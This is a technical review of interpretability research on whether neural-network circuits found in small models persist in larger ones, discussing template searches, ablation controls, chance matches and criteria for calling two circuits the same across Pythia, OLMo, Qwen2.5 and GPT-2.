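*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different Clock and Pizza are. It re-examines one of the Pizza networks from *The Clock and the Pizza* and argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In the networks, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers,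 and the clusters together leave one candidate. In one cluster of the re-examined network, a neuron that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. On this account, the algorithm is stable and only its implementation varies.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a similar split in a broader set of tasks. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure in which any two elements combine to give a third. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, for example, because one rearrangement followed by another is itself a rearrangement. Mathematicians can write each element as a matrix in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Such a scheme is called a representation, and each finite group has a known, finite list of basic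 ones. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues describe has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

They examined two architectures on seven groups, with four random starting points for each combination, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But the networks differed in which representations they used, and how many. In 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, with the same architecture and data, most networks used two representations, some used more, and the choice varied from run to run. A researcher who compared one small network with one large one could easily have mistaken this random variation for an effect of size.

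Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn the simplest representations available. The networks loosely tended to do so, but they commonly learned more complex ones. The transformers also consistently used fewer representations than the plainer networks, despite having more parameters. The claim that the networks share an algorithm is not settled either, because it appears to be the first of the rival accounts in the algebra dispute that Barez and colleagues describe.

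The assumption that simple mechanisms persist more often is unproven, and if it is false, studying mostly simple mechanisms could lead researchers to underestimate persistence. With 60% persistence for simple mechanisms and 80% for complex ones, the same lopsided sample would give 62% when the true rate was 72%. In language models an upward bias still seems more likely, because researchers favour tasks for which somebody has already found a tidy circuit, and they have more chances to find a mechanism that recurs in many models. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly.

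### A few model families supply most of the results

The choice of model matters as well as the choice of task. The best count of which models researchers study comes from a neighbouring field, research on what transformer language models know about syntax. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles from that field, published up to July 2025, and recorded more than 3,000 individual results. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right, accounted for 30% of the results. BERT and its variants made up 58%, and the four most-studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) made up 62%.

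Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many research questions. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a model, but as a result most of the evidence comes from one design. Only 13% of the studies compared BERT-style models with models that generate text from left to right.

Most studies also dealt with formal topics, such as parts of speech and subject-verb agreement, which existing software makes relatively easy to test. Far fewer dealt with topics that involve both syntax and meaning, such as which person a pronoun refers to. On a standard English benchmark, models scored a median of over 85% on every type of agreement, and below 75% on most of the types that involve meaning. Researchers therefore concentrated on roughly the same phenomena that models handle best, and choosing topics this way produces a sample of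 mostly simple mechanisms.

The review covers research on syntax, not circuits in general, and only 19% of its studies intervened on a model's internals to test causes. Circuit researchers rely much more on GPT-2 and Pythia than on BERT, so the review's percentages don't apply to their work. For interpretability as a whole, there is only a looser statement by Sharkey and colleagues that the vast majority of work has focused on three model families: one type of image network, BERT-style models and GPT-style models. Most of this work therefore can't show whether a finding is specific to one family or true of neural networks in general.

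Concentration on a few families need not push the persistence rate up, but it makes the evidence thinner than a count of papers suggests. Ten findings about Pythia all depend on one architecture and one training recipe. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data of this kind:

effective number of findings = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where n is the number of findings, m the number per family, and r how alike findings from the same family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With invented figures of 20 findings, ten from each of two families, and r = 0.5, the effective number is 20 ÷ 5.5, or about 3.6.

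### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh's May 2026 study compares two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, at similar sizes. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values, the sets of numbers that determine which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

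Venkatesh tested the indirect-object task, induction on repeated random tokens, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. He acknowledges that he chose these three because earlier literature supported them. For each model, he ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of its performance. He ran the factual test twice, once on the facts that each model knew and once on the facts that every model in the family knew.

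| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

He uses these counts to argue that attention design matters more than parameter count. He adds that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than people assume.

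The two columns on facts also show the effect of choosing tasks that the smallest model can do. Pythia-6.9B knew 357 of the 493 facts, but only 84 were known to all three Pythia models. Four ablations were enough to cause an 80% loss on the 357 facts, while the same loss on the 84 shared facts took 93. These figures are compatible because an 80% loss on 357 facts leaves about 71 correct answers, and those could be mostly the easy ones. Requiring that the smallest model can do the task therefore changed the description of the largest model's circuit from very concentrated to very diffuse. This is one model in one preprint, but direct evidence of the effect is rare.

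The comparison between families is less secure. Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges this and adds that only comparing matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate the cause. He also gave the two families factual prompts in different formats.

The ablation counts are not directly comparable either. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 affects every head that uses it, which means six heads in the 1.5-billion model and seven in the other two. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore affect as many as 42 heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-6.9B. The models also differ in their total number of heads. Pythia-160M has 144, so its factual "circuit" of 135 includes nearly all of them, whereas 93 heads are about 9% of the total in Pythia-6.9B.

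Some of the ablations may also have done general damage. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for both the indirect-object task and factual recall are in layer 0, the first layer, whose output feeds everything after it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same head ranks first for both tasks, as one would expect if removing it impaired the model's processing of any text. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but this control doesn't show whether ablating a head in layer 0 does general damage. A matched control would ablate something else in layer 0. Testing the ablated model on unrelated text would show whether it could still process language, but Venkatesh reports no such test.

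There is some evidence against general damage. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablating the top head reversed the model's preference between the two names, from 1.37 in favour of the right one to 1.03 in favour of the wrong one. General damage should instead have left the preference near zero. But the wrong name appears twice in the sentence, and a damaged model might default to repeating it.

The paper's table also gives one ablation for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while a passage in the text gives eight. The discrepancy matters because Venkatesh's abstract, which the machine-learning conference ICML also lists, presents a sudden "phase transition" between the smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models as a main finding. If the table is right, the number of heads does not change at all, but their location does. The top head for factual recall moves from layer 4 to layer 0, and the top head for the indirect-object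 task moves from the last layer to the first. The change in location is more important for persistence, since a circuit of one head at every size may still not be the same circuit.

### The case for starting with easy tasks

Researchers can reasonably defend these choices on the grounds that simple, widely used mechanisms may matter most. In the invented model, 40% of mechanisms are simple, and simple mechanisms persist at a rate of 90%, compared with 40% for the rest. If the model relies on simple mechanisms for 90% of what it does, then weighting each mechanism by how much the model uses it gives a persistence rate of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, the same as in the lopsided sample. That figure is too high as an estimate of the share of mechanisms that persist, but accurate as an estimate of the share of the model's everyday work that those mechanisms do.

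That is a good answer for someone who wants to understand ordinary behaviour, but not for someone worried about deception, because a model might deceive only rarely and in ways that no simple task would reveal.

Easy tasks also make a failed search easier to interpret. When a search for a complicated mechanism fails, the mechanism may be absent or the method may be too weak, and researchers often can't tell which. Chughtai and colleagues could say which representations their networks had failed to learn only because the full list was already known from mathematics. They still hoped that a "periodic table" of universal features might exist for real tasks, even though individual networks would use different entries.

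Starting with easy cases is sensible, but the field has been slow to move to harder ones. In 2026, Venkatesh used three tasks that researchers had been studying since at least 2022, and he leaves open whether his results would hold for circuits behind deception or goal-directed reasoning.

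## Searching large models for mechanisms already known

Once researchers have worked out a mechanism in a small model, they can look for it in a larger one without analysing the larger model from scratch. They turn the mechanism into a template, usually the attention pattern that a certain type of head should show, and check which heads in the larger model fit it. Tigges and colleagues did something similar when they tested larger Pythia models for steps they had worked out in the 160-million-parameter model.

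A template search can overstate persistence, because a large model has more heads that might match the template by chance. It can't measure coverage, because researchers search only for mechanisms they already know from the small model.

### How a template search works

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, describes a search for induction heads in enough detail to follow:

1. Write 2,000 test sequences of 256 tokens, each of which contains a random pair of tokens, A and B, and ends with A again. An induction head should attend from the second A to the B.
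2. Score every head by how much attention it gives to B, compared with what B would get if the head attended to all positions equally.
3. Keep the heads that score at least 50.
4. Ablate those heads together and measure how often the model still predicts B.
5. Ablate equally many randomly chosen heads from the same layers. This is a matched random control, and it shows how much damage chance alone would do.
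6. If the chosen heads do much more damage than the random ones, report that the model has an induction circuit.

The score in step 2 is

score = attention to the target positions ÷ (1/(T − k)),

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, an even share is about 0.4%, so a head needs to put roughly 20% of its attention on B to score 50. In a 20-token sentence no head could score above 19, so a threshold chosen for long sequences may not work for short ones.

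Xu chose the threshold on Pythia-410M, where ablating every head above it reduced accuracy to zero. Xu then checked it on three larger models, where the heads above it still captured at least 94% of the effect. But in Pythia-1B, a threshold of 50 gives a circuit of three heads and a threshold of 30 gives six, so the reported size of a circuit depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

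The search found a small induction circuit in every model. This result means less for the larger models, because they could hardly do the test. Pythia-1B predicted B in 4.05% of the sequences, and OLMo 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, in 1%, or about 20 of the 2,000. An ablation that removes those 20 correct answers shows that the heads have some effect, but not that they contribute much to how the model processes ordinary text.

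Ablating heads as a group can also hide the fact that some of them contribute little. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu ablated six heads picked by a more general measure of specialisation, and accuracy on the induction test fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Ablating random heads lowered it to 10.6%. But three of the six were previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and ablating any one of those three alone lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

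### The chance of a lucky match

Suppose that a head with nothing to do with the mechanism passes the template with probability 0.001. In a model with H heads, the chance that at least one passes by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^H.

| Model | Heads | Chance of at least one lucky pass | Expected lucky passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 12% | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 13% | 0.14 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 32% | 0.38 |
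| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 64% | 1.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 5,120 | 99% | 5.12 |

The relevant count here is the number of heads, which doesn't always rise with the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has fewer heads than Pythia-160M, but its heads are larger.

This could make persistence seem to rise with size when it doesn't. Suppose that 60% of a small model's mechanisms persist at every size, that the search always finds them, and that researchers report a match if even one head passes by chance. In a model with 144 heads, where the chance of a false match is 13%, they would measure a persistence rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 13% = 65%. In a model with 1,024 heads, where that chance is 64%, they would measure 0.6 + 0.4 × 64% = 86%.

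The calculation assumes that heads pass or fail independently, which is unlikely. Heads in one layer read the same input, and all the heads in a model train together. If lucky passes cluster, the chance of getting at least one is lower than in the table, but the expected number stays the same. So a model with any lucky passes will tend to have several, and several matching heads look more like a circuit than one does.

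The figure of 0.001 is invented, and it may be much too high for a strict template. Xu estimated the noise by scoring heads on randomly chosen positions instead of the correct one, 500 times per model. In every model, 99% of those scores were below 2, so sampling noise is very unlikely to push a head's score above 50. Looser templates are more prone to chance matches. Some searches have no threshold and take the five best-fitting heads, so they return five heads from any model, however poor the fit.

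A head can also fit a template for the wrong reason. Successor heads usually attend to the current token, so in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu searched for them by comparing each head's attention to the current token with its attention to other positions. The top-scoring head in Pythia-1B gave only 7% of its attention to the current token and 91% to the previous one. It scored well because it had almost no attention left for the remaining positions. Correcting for the number of heads would not catch this error, because the head would pass again on fresh data.

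### What ablation adds

Ablation reduces the problem because a head that matches by chance also has to pass a second, different test. If 5% of the heads that match by chance also do more damage than random heads when ablated, the probability of a false match falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 per head. For Pythia-6.9B, the probability of at least one false match falls from 64% to 5%.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a strong statistical match failed this second test. The researchers ran GPT-2 Small on 300 indirect-object prompts and compared 24,576 features of the model's internal activity between the prompts it got right and those it got wrong. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 146 features still differed. The strongest was about 56 times more active on the failures. An automatic labeller had described it as responding to cryptographic keys, but it was responding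 to the word "keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which one person gives another "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. If the feature had caused these failures, switching it off should have helped, but accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

Ablation can also produce false negatives. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which mapped the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, found backup name-mover heads that start copying the right name only when the regular name-movers are ablated. A researcher who ablates a real name-mover may therefore see little change and wrongly reject the match.

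The matched random control needs several draws, because a single random set of heads may be unusually harmless or important. In OLMo 1B, ablating five S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy on the indirect-object task by 32 percentage points. Ablating the first random set raised accuracy by 5 points, and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* describes the contrast as "essentially infinite". Across ten random sets, ablation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The drop from ablating the S-inhibition heads was still about five times that average.

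Such ratios are unstable when the control has almost no effect. For name-mover heads in the OLMoE model, Xu reports a ratio of 34, from a drop of 18 points against an average drop of 0.5 for random heads. The ten random results varied so much that their true average could plausibly be anywhere from no drop to a drop of 3.7 points, and at 3.7 the ratio would be about five. Reporting the two drops and the spread of the random results is safer than reporting the ratio.

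The control is also weak in a model's first layer, where ablating almost any heads hurts performance. Ablating five supposed successor heads there lowered OLMo 1B's score on a sequence task by 81 points, but ablating random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 on average.

### Four tasks in three models

The main experiment in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, published in June 2026, applies several templates to each of four tasks in three models. The tasks are the indirect-object task, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, in which the model must recall which of two people lives in which city. The models are Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token, because it sends each token through 8 of the 64 specialised subnetworks in each layer.

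Xu took four templates for the indirect-object task from the GPT-2 Small circuit. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu ablated the heads that fit each template. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model ranks the right name above all other tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Previous-token | Induction | Name-mover | S-inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
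| Pythia-1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

All three models scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. OLMoE's accuracy is lower because it often gave a higher score to a word that was not a name. But the most damaging template was previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the search procedure transfers between models but the circuit it finds does not.

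Xu's striking result for previous-token heads in Pythia does not seem to come from general damage to the model, since ablating the same heads did not hurt its performance on the greater-than task. But the table of ten-draw controls omits both variable binding and the previous-token template, even though that template is the main one in five of the twelve combinations of task and model.

The three models look more alike in the study's other results. In Pythia, ablating the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model slightly prefer the wrong name, so the familiar heads matter there too. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but reduced the average score gap between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore seem to contribute in all three models. Assigning each model a single main template based on accuracy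 hides this similarity.

Xu's Pythia result also seems to conflict with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name-mover and copy-suppression heads explained over 70% of the last step of the task across a range of Pythia sizes that includes 1 billion parameters. In Xu's experiment, ablating the name-movers made Pythia-1B more accurate. The two studies picked heads differently, which may explain much of the difference. Xu took the five heads whose attention most favoured the right name, whereas Tigges and colleagues also required a name-mover to copy what it attended to. Tigges and colleagues also measured effects along a single route through the model, where backup heads can compensate less.

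Xu claims that, across all four tasks, no two of the twelve combinations share the same main template with a similar effect. The claim depends heavily on what counts as similar. For variable binding, previous-token heads are the main template in both OLMo and OLMoE. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 32 points in OLMo, from 79%, and by 38 points in OLMoE, from 91%. Each model lost about two-fifths of its accuracy, so the two effects look similar.

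Variable binding also produced the clearest failure of a template. Xu looked for heads in Pythia-1B that attend to the right city. Ablating the five that best fit this template raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so they were hurting performance. Four of them mainly attend to the first token of the text, a common default for heads that are otherwise inactive. When Xu excluded such heads, the next five did support the task, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 16 points. In OLMo, the same exclusion removed the heads that supported the task.

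On greater-than, OLMo 1B was right 99.6% of the time, and no ablation that Xu tried lowered this by more than about a percentage point. Ablating the heads identified with the best template did shrink the score gap between right and wrong answers, so those heads have some effect on the task. But none of the templates describes what keeps OLMo's answers correct when those heads are gone.

This bears on scale only indirectly, because the three models are about the same size in active parameters and differ in architecture, training data or both. But it suggests that a search for a GPT-2 Small template in a large model of another family could fail for reasons unrelated to size. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained one 51-million-parameter architecture six times on the same codeword-retrieval task, changing only the random seed,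 and the search selected a different set of heads each time. The comparison of billion-parameter models includes only one training run of each.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* is also a preprint by a single author, and one of its background claims conflicts with earlier work.

### Whether GPT-2 Small can do the indirect-object task

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* states that GPT-2 Small does not solve the indirect-object task. It reports an accuracy of 13%, with the right name scoring above the wrong one on 57% of prompts, which is close to chance. Wang and colleagues had tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences and found that the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time and gave that name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which also shows that GPT-2 Small can do the task.

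The most likely explanation for the difference in behavior is that Xu tested a different model with the same name. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the companion paper, lists a "GPT-2 124M" that has GPT-2 Small's architecture but not the weights OpenAI released. It was trained on a web dataset called FineWeb using nanoGPT, a public codebase for training such models. The June paper doesn't say which weights it used, so this is an inference.

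Differences in wording probably can't explain it. The worst known object is "the keys", which cuts GPT-2 Small's accuracy to 6.7%. Xu used six objects, and even if one of them had been "the keys", accuracy should still have been around 78%.

If this explanation is right, Xu's results for the three larger models still hold, but the claim that small models cannot be used to check them is wrong. Tigges and colleagues, after all, mapped the circuit in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Running the four templates on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, where researchers already know much of the answer, would be a good test of the templates.

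### Finding structure in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis that tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and it found regions that seemed to respond to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It collects cases in which interpretability methods, including circuit searches and simpler ones, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

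The paper's demonstration uses a randomly initialised BERT, which has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for directions in its internal activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple classifier trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment better than one might expect, presumably because even a random network preserves some information about which words are in the text.

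As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, the correlations are the easy case, since correcting for the number of tests would remove them. Harder cases involve effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. Some problems would remain even with unlimited data. If several explanations fit a network equally well, the evidence can't show which is correct, and the chance of choosing a spurious one rises with the number of candidates. Larger models offer more candidates, so searching them requires a stricter test.

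*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network that lacks the mechanism by construction. For a template search, researchers could randomise the large model's weights and count how many heads still pass, which would replace the invented 0.001 with a measurement. This takes little compute because it needs no training, but it may be too easy a test, because heads in a random network spread their attention widely and would rarely reach a score of 50. A partly trained model, which the paper also suggests, would be a better comparison because it may have sharp attention patterns without the mechanism.

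The same paper gives 1/(B + 1) as the smallest possible p-value for a test that uses B random draws for comparison. Xu's ten draws therefore cannot give a value below 9%, even if the chosen heads do more damage than every random set. Twenty draws could give a value below the conventional 5% threshold.

### Circuits that overlap across tasks

Ablating a circuit can hurt performance on a task more than ablating random components does, even if the circuit is not very specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, tested this on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the indirect-object task, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

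For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more harm than ablating a random set with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. The difference between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was 0.7 percentage points with edge attribution patching, the method Tigges and colleagues used, and 5.4 points with a second method. When the researchers built circuits from individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

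The circuits for different tasks were similar because they shared most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. The choice of method also made a large difference. With edge attribution patching, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap score of 0.56, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical circuits. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task scored only 0.23.

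This is a serious problem for claims that a circuit persists. A researcher could find "the addition circuit" in two models and confirm with ablation and a random control that it matters in both, yet have found only components that each model needs for every task. Ablating the circuit for an unrelated task would be a stricter control than ablating random components.

Searches for a few specialised heads are probably less exposed to this problem. Of the 17 shared components in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks, which most head templates don't cover. Xu's previous-token heads in Pythia were crucial for one task and irrelevant to another, so sets of heads can be specific to a task. But a loose template could easily pick up heads like the three shared ones in Llama. One mainly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant, regardless of the task.

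### The case for template search

Template search takes little compute. A model computes all its attention patterns whenever it processes text, so researchers can score a thousand heads in the same runs as a hundred. Tigges and colleagues' full circuit search required too much compute above 2.8 billion parameters. Template search may therefore be the only feasible kind of search for many large models.

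Searching for a known mechanism also tests a prediction. Someone who explores a large model freely can usually think of a role for whatever heads turn up, whereas a researcher using a template from a small model has committed to a role in advance. Trying several templates weakens this protection. If a researcher tries four, each with a 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 19%. Xu acknowledges the worry that trying many templates is "a fishing expedition" and responds with the random controls. These help, but running a control for each template doesn't correct for the number of templates tried.

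The search can also fail. Of the twelve pairings of template and model for the indirect-object task, only five lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and the induction template had almost no effect in any of the three models. Xu published all twelve results. A template search that reports its failures is decent evidence about whether a particular mechanism recurs. To learn what else the large model contains, researchers would also have to search in the other direction, starting from the large model.

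## Deciding when two mechanisms count as the same

Whichever model a search starts from, researchers must judge whether the large model's circuit is the same mechanism as the small model's. The answer can depend on the test they use. The indirect-object circuit that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads. It matches the other models' circuits if any head that detects the repeated name counts, but not if both circuits must contain the same types of head.

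### One pair of circuits, three verdicts

Suppose a researcher finds an indirect-object circuit in a small model and another in a large one, and compares them in three ways. The figures and thresholds are invented.

| Criterion | Rule for "same" | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Each circuit keeps at least 80% of its own model's performance | 88% and 84% | Same |
| Algorithm | Each of the small model's three steps explains at least half of the effect at that step in the large model | 75%, 60% and 35% | Partly the same |
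| Component overlap | Overlap of at least 0.5, matching heads by type and relative depth | 0.19 | Different |

The overlap score is the Jaccard index:

overlap = shared components ÷ components in either circuit.

Here the small model's circuit has 12 heads, the large model's has 20, and 5 heads match, so the overlap is 5 ÷ (12 + 20 − 5) = 0.19. Even if all 12 heads had counterparts, the overlap would be only 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. Circuits tend to grow with the model, and this score counts the added heads as differences.

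The functional rule has the opposite weakness. It would count the Clock and Pizza methods of adding numbers as the same mechanism, because it requires only that each circuit works. So a claim such as "60% of mechanisms persist" doesn't mean much unless the researcher says which rule they used.

### How a loose or late criterion raises the rate

Suppose the researcher cares about whether the algorithm persists, and it does so for 60% of the small model's mechanisms. A practical test will miss some of these and wrongly accept some of the rest:

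measured rate = 60% × (share of real matches accepted) + 40% × (share of non-matches accepted).

| Criterion (invented) | Real matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | Measured persistence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 30% |

Choosing the criterion after seeing the results has much the same effect as choosing a loose one. Suppose 60% of the pairs a researcher compares are real matches, and the researcher has three criteria, each of which accepts every real match and 20% of non-matches. Any one criterion would give a measured match rate of 68%. If the researcher reports a match whenever at least one criterion is satisfied, and the criteria's errors are independent, 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of non-matches will be accepted and the measured rate will rise to 80%. In practice the errors would be correlated, so the increase would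 be smaller.

Researchers can change the criterion for sameness after seeing their results without acting in bad faith. For example, someone who finds the expected heads in unexpected layers can reasonably decide that layers were never important, but might have counted the layers as evidence if they had matched. Fixing the criterion in advance prevents this.

### Trott's five axes

Trott argues that interpretability researchers have no agreed way to decide which models a finding applies to. He defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data. Researchers study a small sample of instances and want to draw conclusions about others, but nobody has defined the population, so nobody can say whether the sample represents it. The available models are a poor guide to the range of possible models, because people trained them for scientific or commercial reasons.

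He considers the objection that automated tools will make generalisation unnecessary, since researchers could simply analyse each new model. His reply is that they would still need a vocabulary for describing how the results resemble each other. He proposes five axes on which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

- Functional: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
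- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, as when an induction head relies on a previous-token head.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar geometric structures in the models' weights or activity.

Trott regards agreement on the functional axis as the minimum standard for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement on other axes would strengthen the case. A head's number within its layer is not one of the axes because the numbering is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job even in two training runs of one architecture.

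The axes make claims more precise, but they also give researchers five chances to find agreement. A paper that reports agreement on two axes is more convincing if it also reports the results for the other three.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tried out two of the axes, developmental and positional, on previous-token heads. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and scored every head by its average attention to the preceding token:

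score = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i−1), summed over tokens i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i−1) is the share of its attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it. He then tracked the highest score in each model.

At every size, the highest score began to rise sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The correlation between these trajectories averaged 0.99 for two runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. The 0.99 is the benchmark, since models of different sizes can't be expected to agree better than two runs of the same model. The 0.95 is therefore good evidence that the heads form at similar times. It is little evidence of whether they end up equally specialised, because two curves that rose together would correlate perfectly even if one rose twice as far.

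Layer position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Across sizes, attention to the previous token showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. As in Chughtai and colleagues' small networks, variation between runs could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

The positional findings also depended on how Trott scored the heads. They changed when he divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, but the developmental findings held.

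He measured only attention patterns and did not test whether the heads affected the models' predictions. The experiment therefore does not show whether the heads correspond on the functional axis, the one he considers necessary.

### Whether the number of heads explains the higher peaks

Trott also found that larger models had higher peaks of previous-token attention, steeper rises and earlier onsets. But he took the maximum over all of a model's heads, and larger models in this set have more heads. Pythia-70M has 48 and Pythia-410M has 384. If both sets of heads were independent draws from the same distribution, the highest score would belong to the larger model with probability

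384 ÷ (384 + 48) = 89%.

So we would expect a result in this direction even if the typical head were no different. If the scores were normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 2.23 standard deviations above the mean for 48 heads and 2.95 for 384, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations.

Trott's fitted line gives an increase in peak attention of 0.07 per unit of log parameters. If the logarithms are base 10, as they are elsewhere in the paper, peak attention rises by about 0.05 between 70 and 410 million parameters. The larger model's greater number of heads would produce that increase on its own if scores varied between heads with a standard deviation of about 0.075. If the logarithms are natural, the increase is 0.12 and the required standard deviation is 0.17. Neither standard deviation seems implausible for a score that runs from 0 to 1 and is far higher for a few specialised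 heads than for the rest.

The number of heads could therefore account for the whole difference in peaks, though this calculation is crude. Heads in one model are not independent, their scores are unlikely to be normally distributed, and a score can't exceed 1. The earlier onset and steeper rise come from the same maximum, so the number of heads may explain them too. Trott doesn't correct for this in his main analysis, but his code and data are public, so it would be easy to repeatedly draw 48 heads at random from Pythia-410M and compare each draw's maximum with Pythia-70M's.

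### Different circuits that behave alike

Component overlap needs a baseline for how much a circuit changes when nothing relevant has changed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides one for Pythia. In its main task, the model reads a series of unrelated words, sees the first five again, and has to supply the word that followed them the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data and used three samples of words at each frequency. Comparing the circuits for samples of the same frequency gives the baseline.

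| Model | Possible connections | Overlap, same frequency | Overlap, different frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Pythia-1.4B's circuits for copying rare and common words have an overlap of 0.366. This is weak evidence that the model copies them in different ways, because repeating the search on words of the same frequency gives an overlap of only 0.385.

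The circuits also did much the same thing. A circuit found on one sample had 99–102% of its original accuracy on another sample of the same frequency. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency helped with the other frequencies 81–97% as much as with their own. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

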